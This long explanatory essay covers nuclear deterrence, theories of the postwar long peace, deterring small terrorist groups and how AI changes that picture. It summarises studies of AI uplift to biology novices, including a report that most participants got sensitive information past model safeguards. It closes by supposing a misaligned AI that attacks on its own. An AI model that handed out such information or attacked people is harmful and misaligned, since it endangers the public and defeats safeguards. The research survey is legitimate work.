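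Attacks on such bases are dangerous even if the attacker is not targeting the nuclear weapons. Many aircraft and missiles in both countries can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a Pakistani commander losing them could not rule out that India was trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces. Fear of losing nuclear weapons is a reason to use them early. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), listed the conflict among events "challenging nuclear deterrence logic" in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

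Waltz's central prediction has held between India and Pakistan, which have had about six serious crises since 1998 without using a nuclear weapon. That is too few crises to show that the risk is small. Even if each had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, the two countries would have had a 53 percent chance of getting through all six without it.

### Three large arsenals

SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantling. The American figure below is the lower end of the range The News reports for the two largest stockpiles. The British figure is the total minus the other figures.

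| Country | Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 |
| United States | About 3,700 |
| China | About 620 |
| France | About 290 |
| United Kingdom | About 225 |
| India | About 190 |
| Pakistan | About 170 |
| Israel | About 90 |
| North Korea | About 60 |

By this count, the United States and Russia still have by far the largest nuclear arsenals. But China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

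Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, explain why American planners worry anyway. They think a joint Russian and Chinese attack is extremely unlikely. The harder problem is the "third man in": if Russia struck first and the United States retaliated, China would face an American force that had suffered one attack and used many of its surviving weapons. Russia might therefore expect the United States to hesitate before retaliating.

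Suppose a share s of American warheads survives each attack, and retaliating against one country takes R warheads. Against one rival, the United States needs R/s warheads. To survive Russia's attack, retaliate, survive China's and retaliate again, it needs R(1 + s)/s²:

| Share surviving each attack | Warheads needed per retaliation | Total for one rival | Total for two in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
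| 50% | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 25% | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

If every warhead survived, a second rival would only double the number required. Warheads on submarines at sea are the most likely to survive, but American planners do not want to depend on submarines alone.

Lieber and Press would reduce R instead. Current American policy forbids aiming at civilians, so planners have to target hundreds of military sites, many of them hardened, and each new Chinese silo adds another. Lieber and Press propose keeping the option of striking military targets in response to smaller attacks, but threatening to answer a massive attack on the American homeland with about 100 warheads on the attacker's cities. They point out that the present plans would also kill millions of civilians. Their proposal would still make killing civilians a deliberate aim,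 and they concede that it would raise serious questions under international law.

Without a change of this kind, they expect the United States to add warheads and Russia and China to respond. An arms race among three countries is also harder to settle than one between two. Two rivals can agree to have equal forces. But if each of three countries insists on matching the other two combined, no treaty can satisfy them all, because three positive numbers can't each be as large as the sum of the other two.

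## Why the great powers did not fight: rival explanations

The danger of having three large arsenals depends partly on why the first two never led to a war. The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the absence of such a war a name in his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*. International Policy Digest quotes his claim that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" that century. Gaddis knew that many people had died in limited and civil wars over the same years, and he asked whether "peace" was a stretch. He used the word to mean that the system had stayed stable.

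Nuclear deterrence was only one of the causes John Lewis Gaddis listed. He also credited bipolarity, satellite reconnaissance, the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union, and how little their economies depended on each other. Both governments had gradually put survival ahead of ideology, and they had learned unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's spheres of influence alone. History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order* quotes his remark that all this came about "without anyone's having designed it". Most of these causes operated together for decades, so it is hard to test how much each one mattered.

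Gaddis later argued, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998), that nuclear weapons had stabilised the Cold War but probably also prolonged it. The West was clearly ahead by the early 1960s, and he wondered why the contest had not ended then.

### Memory and contentment

Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the postwar world might have turned out much the same without the bomb. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started another world war. Both had just won one, remembered how destructive it had been, and dominated the regions they cared about most. In Soviet ideology, victory would come through revolution and subversion, and both governments believed that a small war could easily grow into a large one.

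Mueller thought American industry alone would have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe. If the Soviet army had reached the Atlantic coast, the Soviet Union would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the United States from preparing for a war of attrition. Stalin knew how much American industry could produce, because the United States had sent him more than 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives while it was also fighting Germany and Japan.

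This account predicts that satisfied powers will keep the peace without nuclear weapons, and that states will attack nuclear powers or their allies when they do not expect the fighting to escalate. The United States, for example, could invade Canada without fearing much retaliation, but has no wish to. And Stalin at least accepted North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, even though America had an enormous lead in atomic weapons.

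Mueller compared a nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the 5th, and argued that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying would make neither jump. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), replied that the Second World War had destroyed the governments that started it, but not the Allies. In a conventional war, one side can hope to come out ahead, and to do so quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. For years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win such a war in Europe with small losses.

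Suppose a leader values a quick victory at 100, a long conventional war at −1,000 and a nuclear war at −10,000. If the only possible outcomes of an attack are a quick victory and a long conventional war, he should attack only if he is more than 91 percent sure of the quick victory. If the alternative to a quick victory is nuclear war, he should be more than 99 percent sure. Ambitious leaders have often talked themselves into the first level of confidence, but the second is much harder to reach.

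The difference matters only if someone is tempted to attack. Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons might help against another Hitler or in an extreme crisis over Central Europe, and called this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". He thought such conditions had never come close to arising. That is hard to reconcile with the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis also partly supports him, because without nuclear weapons there would have been no missiles to dispute.

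### Trade, democracy and the value of conquest

Gaddis thought the superpowers' few economic ties helped keep the peace. The older liberal argument is that trade should lead to peace, with or without nuclear weapons, because countries that trade have more to lose from a war. But Britain and Germany were trading heavily when they went to war in 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with very little trade between them.

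*Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* applies Chen's earlier statistical model of armed disputes to wars. It finds no sign that trade or alliances make war less likely, but wars are so rare that a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

Democracy is a stronger explanation. The political scientist Jack Levy called the absence of war between democracies "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in the field, as Waltz notes. Democracy can also explain why Germany feels no need to deter France, which deterrence cannot. But it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy. The Kargil war of 1999 is hard to reconcile with either theory, because India and Pakistan both had elected governments and nuclear weapons.

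Carl Kaysen, the White House aide who had promoted a plan for a small surprise attack in 1961, proposed a third explanation in a 1990 review of Mueller's work. He argued that conquest was no longer profitable. When wealth came from farmland, a conqueror could take the land and the peasants with it, but an industrial economy depends on skilled people who have to cooperate. Jervis similarly argued that modern societies are hard to subdue.

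If Kaysen was right, conquest should have become rarer among rich countries even where nobody had nuclear weapons, and should have stayed tempting where wealth comes from oil or minerals. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait and its oil in 1990 fits this well. Germany's occupation of Western Europe is harder to reconcile with his argument, because the political scientist Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that the Nazis extracted a great deal from modern economies by force. Leaders may also want territory for reasons other than profit. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though doing so made little economic sense.

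### The nuclear taboo

In theory, deterrence restrains a nuclear state least when its enemy has no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition, which developed after Hiroshima, kept the United States from using them in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. Officials came to regard nuclear weapons as something civilised countries do not use, and eventually some hardly considered using them.

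Practical reasons also favored restraint, as they did in Korea, so it is difficult to tell how much the moral reasons mattered. The public's aversion to using nuclear weapons looks weak. In a survey experiment that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Officials who would have to order a strike may feel differently from survey respondents.

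The taboo may also explain the absence of nuclear attacks, but it does not explain why the great powers avoided wars of any kind. A taboo strong enough to prevent any use would reduce r, the chance in the deterrence formula that a threatened state carries out its threat, to zero. Enemies would then have no nuclear reply to fear, and Egypt in 1973 and Argentina in 1982 do seem to have discounted one. Deterrence and the taboo are compatible only if people make an exception for retaliation, or if adversaries at least suspect that they would.

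### Luck

Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars have underestimated the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argued that people tend to treat each crisis that ended well as proof that someone had it under control. Lebow and Stein had already shown that much of what happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 was beyond Kennedy's and Khrushchev's control.

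People who credit luck can accept that leaders were frightened. They argue that fear was not enough, and that some dangerous moments ended safely for unrelated reasons. Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59, and the faulty chip of June 1980 produced nonsensical numbers when it could have produced plausible ones. But some apparent luck was the result of design. Officers could dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because engineers had given them direct access to the sensors.

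The absence of nuclear war sets only a loose limit on how high the risk was. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 93 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 46 percent, and at about 3.8 percent a year it would have been 5 percent. The record is therefore consistent both with very reliable deterrence and with luck comparable to winning a coin toss.

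### Comparing nuclear pairs with other pairs

Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". To test such claims, researchers usually look at every pair of countries in each year and check whether pairs with nuclear weapons fought less often. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars became more likely when only one did. Two nuclear states also seemed to take more risks in small disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

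Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and pointed out that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. If a comparable pair without nuclear weapons fought once a century, a nuclear pair would fight once in 270 million years. Yet Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021) counts only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of observation. When a category contains no wars, the usual statistical model has no upper limit on the effect it can estimate and may return an absurdly large number.

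Using methods they considered better suited to the data, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and neither more nor less belligerent in small disputes. This does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect, because there are too few nuclear pairs for the test to detect anything but a huge effect. If comparable pairs fought once in 500 years, we would expect about two wars in 1,115 years, and chance alone would produce one or none about 35 percent of the time.

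Bailo and Goldsmith also object that the studies compare nuclear pairs with all other pairs, including those like Tanzania and Turkey that have nothing to fight about. Many nuclear pairs have nothing to fight about either, and 25 of the 44 had no recorded conflict. Bailo and Goldsmith tried to construct better comparisons for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they blended other pairs of countries into an artificial pair with a similar history until both states in the real pair had the bomb, then compared what happened afterwards. The paradox would require the real pairs to fight more than the artificial ones, but only one of the three did.

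Evidence from crises supports deterrence somewhat more than evidence from pairs of states does. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states facing a nuclear-armed opponent used violence with more restraint, though they had about as many crises as other states. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares nuclear states with one another and finds that conventional war is much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first, which also fits the paradox.

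Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to extract concessions. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for threats by other states. But nuclear states may have demanded more, and the selection problem that Downes and Glaser describe also applies here.

Some of the violence may also be missing from the data. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that results have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the Americans, and the United States armed Afghan rebels against the Soviets. A dataset that counts only direct fighting would record neither as a conflict between the superpowers.

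### How unusual the long peace is

Levy estimated from the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without a war between the leading powers was about 0.5 percent. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, thought such figures misleading. They found that major powers had often gone 42 years without fighting a particular rival. Britain and France stayed at peace from 1816 to 1940 despite two arms races and a British fear of invasion. Siverson and Ward also found that the United States and Russia had never fought a war against each other, before or after they had nuclear weapons. They added that the Korean War, in which American, British and French troops fought China, arguably interrupted the long peace near its beginning.

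The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of war. If wars arrive at random, Levy's figure implies about one every eight years. Siverson and Ward list nine wars with major powers on both sides from 1816 to 1945, or one every 14 years, and at that rate the chance of 44 years without one is about 5 percent. By 2026, 73 years had passed since the Korean armistice, nearly twice the longest earlier gap on their list. At the same rate, the chance of a gap that long is 0.6 percent. Starting the count just after a war slightly exaggerates how unlikely the gap is. Even so, something about relations between great powers has probably changed since 1945, though the calculation doesn't show what.

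Wars among all countries show much less sign of change. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, extends an analysis he first published in 2018, using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
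| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, by keeping the dates of the wars and drawing their sizes at random from the real ones. A stretch at least as quiet as the one after 1939 had a 62 percent chance of appearing. Such stretches are common because of how the sizes of wars are distributed. Among the larger wars, one at least ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, so a long run of smaller wars can precede an enormous one. The postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance by the usual standard. If the underlying risk has not changed, there is a 43 percent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a century.

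Clauset's method uses only the dates and death tolls of wars, and it can rule out a large fall in the risk of war more easily than a moderate one. He told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a model that also included who fought, where and why might need less time to detect such a fall.

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is the best-known case that war has declined. Pinker measures deaths against population, credits commerce and changing values, and doubts that nuclear weapons did much. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected that this measures a person's risk of dying in a war, not how readily states fight. A war that kills a million people causes 20 deaths per 100,000 in a world of five billion and 11 in a world of nine billion, but the states involved are no more peaceful. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller counted how often countries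 used force relative to their opportunities and found no general decline, apart from a drop after the Cold War, which came decades too late for nuclear weapons to explain it.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb went further, using wars from the past two thousand years to argue that there was "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk". In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) object that a model can fit 565 wars well even if the last 65 followed different rules, just as a few dozen unfair coin tosses can go unnoticed at the end of a long run of fair ones. They add that Cirillo and Taleb have refused to let other researchers examine their data.

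Spagat and van Weezel repeated Clauset's test using deaths per head and including civil wars. With the break at 1945, they could not reject the hypothesis of no change. With the break at 1950, they could reject it for many sizes of war. The later break moves the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War into the earlier, more violent period, so the conclusion depends heavily on where those wars are placed. Other researchers, who estimated the date of the break from the data, have found candidates at 1912, 1950 and 1965. The last two would suit a nuclear explanation, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 and had a fairly secure force by the mid-1960s, but 1912 would not. In any case, most of the wars in these datasets involved no nuclear power on either side.

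### Missing cases and missing historians

Historians cannot rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, so they can only look for attacks that somebody wanted to make and gave up. After 1991, Vojtech Mastny and others who searched the Warsaw Pact's archives found plans for a rapid advance into Western Europe in response to a NATO attack, but none for an unprovoked invasion. Mueller's supporters can say there was nothing to deter. Supporters of deterrence can argue that the generals did not plan an invasion because everyone knew how it would end. The lack of a plan is consistent with both views, since a leader who is thoroughly deterred may never ask for one.

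Private remarks, such as those from October 1962, are better evidence, but they come mostly from crises, when deterrence had already partly failed. There are far fewer from the quiet years, which make up most of the long peace.

There is also a bias that no archive can correct. If nuclear war would leave nobody to study history, every historian will find a record without one, however dangerous the period was. Suppose someone starts out undecided between two views, that the yearly risk since 1949 has been 0.1 percent and that it has been 2 percent:

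| Would a nuclear war have left historians? | Chance that the yearly risk was 2 percent, after 77 years without war |
|---|---|
| Always | 19% |
| Nine times in ten | 20% |
| Never | 50% |

In the last row, an observer learns nothing from 77 years of peace. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should make this correction. Its size depends on how complete the destruction would be, and most of the nuclear wars people have feared, including a Soviet–American war in 1962, would probably have left survivors to record them. The correction is therefore small for nuclear war in general, but large for any catastrophe that would kill everyone, because nobody could have survived one to record it.

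## When the adversary is a small group

Every explanation of the long peace concerns governments that had countries to run, but an adversary could also be a group of thirty people who have stolen a nuclear bomb or grown a dangerous virus. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 said that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy", and many scholars agreed. Others asked whether some of those concepts might still work, in what Perry World House counts as the fourth wave of deterrence research.

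### What thirty people have to lose

A small group has no cities to retaliate against, so H in the formula for deterrence, the harm that retaliation would do to things the attacker values, is small. The group's members may live in the country they plan to attack, where a missile would kill the people the government is trying to protect. Some groups hold land, but they can leave it. When American and Philippine troops attacked the kidnapping gang Abu Sayyaf on the island of Basilan in 2002, the survivors moved to another island. A government could threaten the members' families or home towns, but that would be wrong and might win the group new supporters.

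Members of small groups often care less about surviving than Soviet and American leaders did, but they are seldom indifferent to it. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) counts 41 suicide attacks in all of the 1980s and 174 between 2000 and 2003. But the people who plan such attacks rarely volunteer to carry them out. When members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, they had drivers waiting to take them away.

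The attacker is also harder to identify. A bomb in a van has no trajectory to trace, and an outbreak of disease may look natural for days or weeks. Aum had already released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. The police suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma, and the cult was free to attack Tokyo nine months later. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible, an Army scientist who had helped with the investigation.

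A government has no hotline to a small group, although a go-between can sometimes carry messages. A hotline would not help much anyway, because the government could not reassure the group. Deterrence works only if an adversary can stay safe by holding back, and the police will hunt people who have a weapon of mass destruction whether or not they use it. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders apparently attacked the Tokyo subway to disrupt a police raid they expected, because they thought they had little to gain by waiting.

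The group also has no government to restrain its members. Khrushchev could reject Castro's advice in October 1962 because Soviet officers controlled the weapons in Cuba. The leader of a small group has less power over followers who want more violence, since they can leave and start their own. Members can also restrain a group by informing on it. If each of thirty members has a 2 percent chance of going to the police, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one will. In a group of five, the chance is only 10 percent.

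Two problems that worried Cold War planners almost disappear when the adversary is a small group. A group of thirty people cannot destroy a country's police and army in a first strike. The government also does not risk losing its own cities by punishing the group, unless the group has hidden more weapons. The group will probably believe the threat of punishment, but it may have little to lose if the government carries it out.

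### A million possible attackers

Cold War deterrence had to work mainly on two governments. Against small groups, it has to work on everyone who can get the weapon. Let N be the number of such actors, and let p now stand for the chance that any one of them attacks in a given year. One actor holds back with chance 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with chance (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

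1 − (1 − p)^N

| Actors able to attack | Each has a 1 in 1 million chance of attacking | Each has a 1 in 10 million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% |

If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the risk of an attack that year is 63 percent. The chance of getting through five years without one is less than 1 percent, even though almost every actor is peaceful. Making each actor ten times less likely to attack lowers the yearly risk to 9.5 percent, but it returns to 63 percent if ten times as many people then acquire the weapon.

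Real attackers are not fully independent, because one attack may inspire others. For the same average p, such imitation makes both years with no attacks and years with several attacks more likely.

### Easy nukes

When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

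Bostrom imagines a world where people could make nuclear weapons from common materials such as batteries and glass. A government there might ban research in nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery. It could confiscate these materials, but people would hide some. He expects that people would destroy many cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

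The threat of retaliation fails against small groups because some people would attack whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. Even if the threat of punishment deterred everyone else and the police caught all of these people afterwards, the cities they attacked would already have been destroyed.

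Halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by far less than half. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to ruin civilisation, and each factor of ten between one and a million is equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent ruin in only about one case in twenty. Bostrom similarly estimates that it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

A weapon that takes more work to make can still threaten civilisation if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom compares two weapons, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. In a world where many groups could do this, most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

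Bostrom's answer is to stop attackers before they act, which would require extremely close surveillance. In one version, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such surveillance, which he considers well known. One is that a government could use the same surveillance to stop every opponent. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for individuals.

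### Threatening a cause instead of a life

Trager and Zagorcheva think that governments can deter most terrorist groups from at least some kinds of attack. A large attack needs people to pay for it, supply it and hide the attackers, and many of these helpers want to keep their money and their freedom. A government can freeze a rich donor's bank account, for example.

They also recommend threatening people early, when an attack is still unlikely to succeed. Suppose a recruit values a successful attack at 1,000 and a prison term at −300. When the plan has a 2 percent chance of working, joining it is worth only 20 to him, and a 10 percent chance of prison is enough to deter him. Once the plan has a 60 percent chance of working, joining is worth 600, and even certain imprisonment would not deter him.

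Some members fear neither prison nor death, but they still care about their cause, which a government can threaten. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel army in the southern Philippines, wanted self-government for its region and had worked with al-Qaida and its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiah. After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to add the Front to the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder to raise money abroad. In November 2002 the Front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the other two groups, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence against kidnappers.

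Trager and Zagorcheva admit they can only speculate about how much the threats helped the Front's peace talks with the Philippine government, which had begun before 2001. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014 in return for self-government, which fits Trager and Zagorcheva's view that an offer matters as much as a threat.

Their other main example has held up less well. In 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon to break the armed movement Hezbollah, and about 400,000 people fled. Hezbollah kept fighting, but it agreed not to attack targets inside Israel if Israel stopped attacking Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote in the winter of 2005–06 that this agreement had generally held. In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and in the war that followed it fired thousands of rockets into Israel. Ten years of partial restraint is still an achievement for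 deterrence. But both Hezbollah and the Front were more like small states than like thirty people in a flat, because they had thousands of fighters, land and a population to answer to.

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nothing can deter a highly motivated group whose wishes are exactly opposed to the government's, because there is no outcome that both would prefer to a fight. They thought that only parts of al-Qaida fitted this description for the United States. They warn that such a group may seem deterred while it prepares a bigger attack.

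### Tracing a bomb to its sponsor

A government might also give a nuclear bomb to terrorists. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that this makes sense only for a leader who expects to stay anonymous, since a leader who did not fear retaliation could use the bomb himself. Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they looked at how often investigators had identified the group behind ordinary terrorist attacks.

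| Type of attack | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

Governments search harder after deadlier attacks. In *The Sham of All Fears*, in a discussion below the summary by Lieber and Press (2013), Press says investigators identify attackers mostly through intercepted messages, informers and diplomacy, and less through chemical analysis of bomb debris. They would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. A leader would entrust a nuclear bomb only to a group he had worked with for years, and that long relationship would reveal him as the sponsor. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

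The argument holds at lower rates than these. In the earlier example, the threat deters the known attacker if the victim has more than a one-in-three chance of identifying who was responsible. Even if investigators found the group 73 percent of the time and then found its sponsor only half the time, the combined chance would be 37 percent, still above one in three. The last row covers a small sample of 37 attacks, but the true rate is unlikely to be below about 86 percent.

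The number of suspects has grown since 2013. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and by mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Three suspects are still few enough to investigate, but a president might hesitate to retaliate without knowing which one was guilty.

A reader of the summary asked whether a government could blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press predicted that an adviser who proposed this to Iran's supreme leader would be hanged. He conceded that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a regime collapsed.

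Terrorists might also steal the material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) calls this a more likely route and puts the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kilograms. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, points out that material might come from an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

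The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* observes that every route to a terrorist bomb depends on some state's deliberate act or negligence, so there is always a government to hold responsible. That gives governments a reason to guard their nuclear stocks. But a threat to retaliate for negligence is hard to believe. If terrorists destroyed an American city with uranium stolen from Russia, an American president would have little reason to bomb Moscow and invite Russian retaliation.

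In a 2018 NDU Press article, the political scientist Graham Allison recalled writing in 2004 that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within ten years unless precautions became much stronger. No such attack happened. Fear of being traced may have restrained possible sponsors, but guards and the difficulty of getting nuclear material may have mattered more.

### A group with no sponsor and no demand

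The arguments about causes and sponsors both depend on finding something or someone to threaten. The figures below are invented, but they show how much this matters:

| Whom the government threatens | Gain from the attack | Chance of punishment | Harm if punished | Expected harm | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that could supply a bomb | 100 | 60% | 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| A donor | 10 | 20% | 300 | 60 | Yes |
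| A group with a local cause | 100 | 80% | 500 | 400 | Yes |
| A group that wants only destruction | 100 | 100% | 20 | 20 | No |

The last group attacks even though it is certain to be caught. It has no territory to gain or negotiations to jeopardize, and if the weapon is cheap, it does not need a donor. Nobody can bargain with it by meeting some of its aims, because no government could accept any of them.

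Lieber and Press's data don't help much here either, because a high rate of attribution deters sponsors that fear retaliation, and this group has no sponsor. Identifying its members is useful mainly for arresting them before they attack again. Lieber and Press's argument also relies on the scarcity of nuclear material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts this with biological weapons, whose raw materials are common in nature, so a novice's lack of skill is one of the main obstacles. A group that grew its own virus might not need a state to help it, either deliberately or through carelessness.

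Aum came close to being such a group. It had no state sponsor, expected the end of the world and sought both nuclear and biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, yet its subway attack killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have. The other passengers survived largely because the cult was bad at making and spreading its weapons, not because it was deterred.

### What AI changes

AI could make such groups more competent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that AI guidance would let a group like Aum do far more damage, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks would be harder to trace. They propose deterrence only between states. Their proposal for terrorists is nonproliferation, which means keeping them from getting dangerous AI systems and the chips that run those systems.

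Experiments so far show that AI helps novices much more on a computer than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult written and programming tasks, some taking up to 13 hours. Those with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting all the help they could have. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

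*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it, though people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

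The two results are compatible, because reading a correct instruction is easier than carrying it out by hand. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, but few of their participants had much experience. Both experiments used models from 2025, so they probably understate what a group could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

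A small improvement in each group's chance of success adds less risk than an increase in the number of groups that can try. Suppose 1,000 groups have the skill to attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and 5 percent of attempts succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.5 percent a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, that chance rises to 0.7 percent. If AI also gives 100 times as many groups the skill to try, the chance rises to 50 percent. AI may also let five people do work that used to take thirty, leaving fewer members who might go to the police.

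The threat of punishment would not deter many of these new groups, but deterrence by denial still could, because even people who are willing to die want their attack to work. Companies that make DNA can refuse orders for dangerous sequences, and AI companies can check who is using their most capable models and for what. These measures reduce the chance of success for every group, including those that no threat would stop.

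AI companies are easier to deter than their most dangerous customers. They have offices, assets and owners who want to avoid lawsuits, much like the donors in Trager and Zagorcheva's argument, so a government can punish them for carelessness. The threat of punishment works less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because punishing the developer later will not remove the copies.

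## When the adversary is an AI system

AI could contribute to three different threats. A government might use it, for instance to find an enemy's submarines, but that government still has cities to lose. A small group might use it to make a weapon, which makes the group more capable without giving it anything more to lose. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, might also attack on its own.

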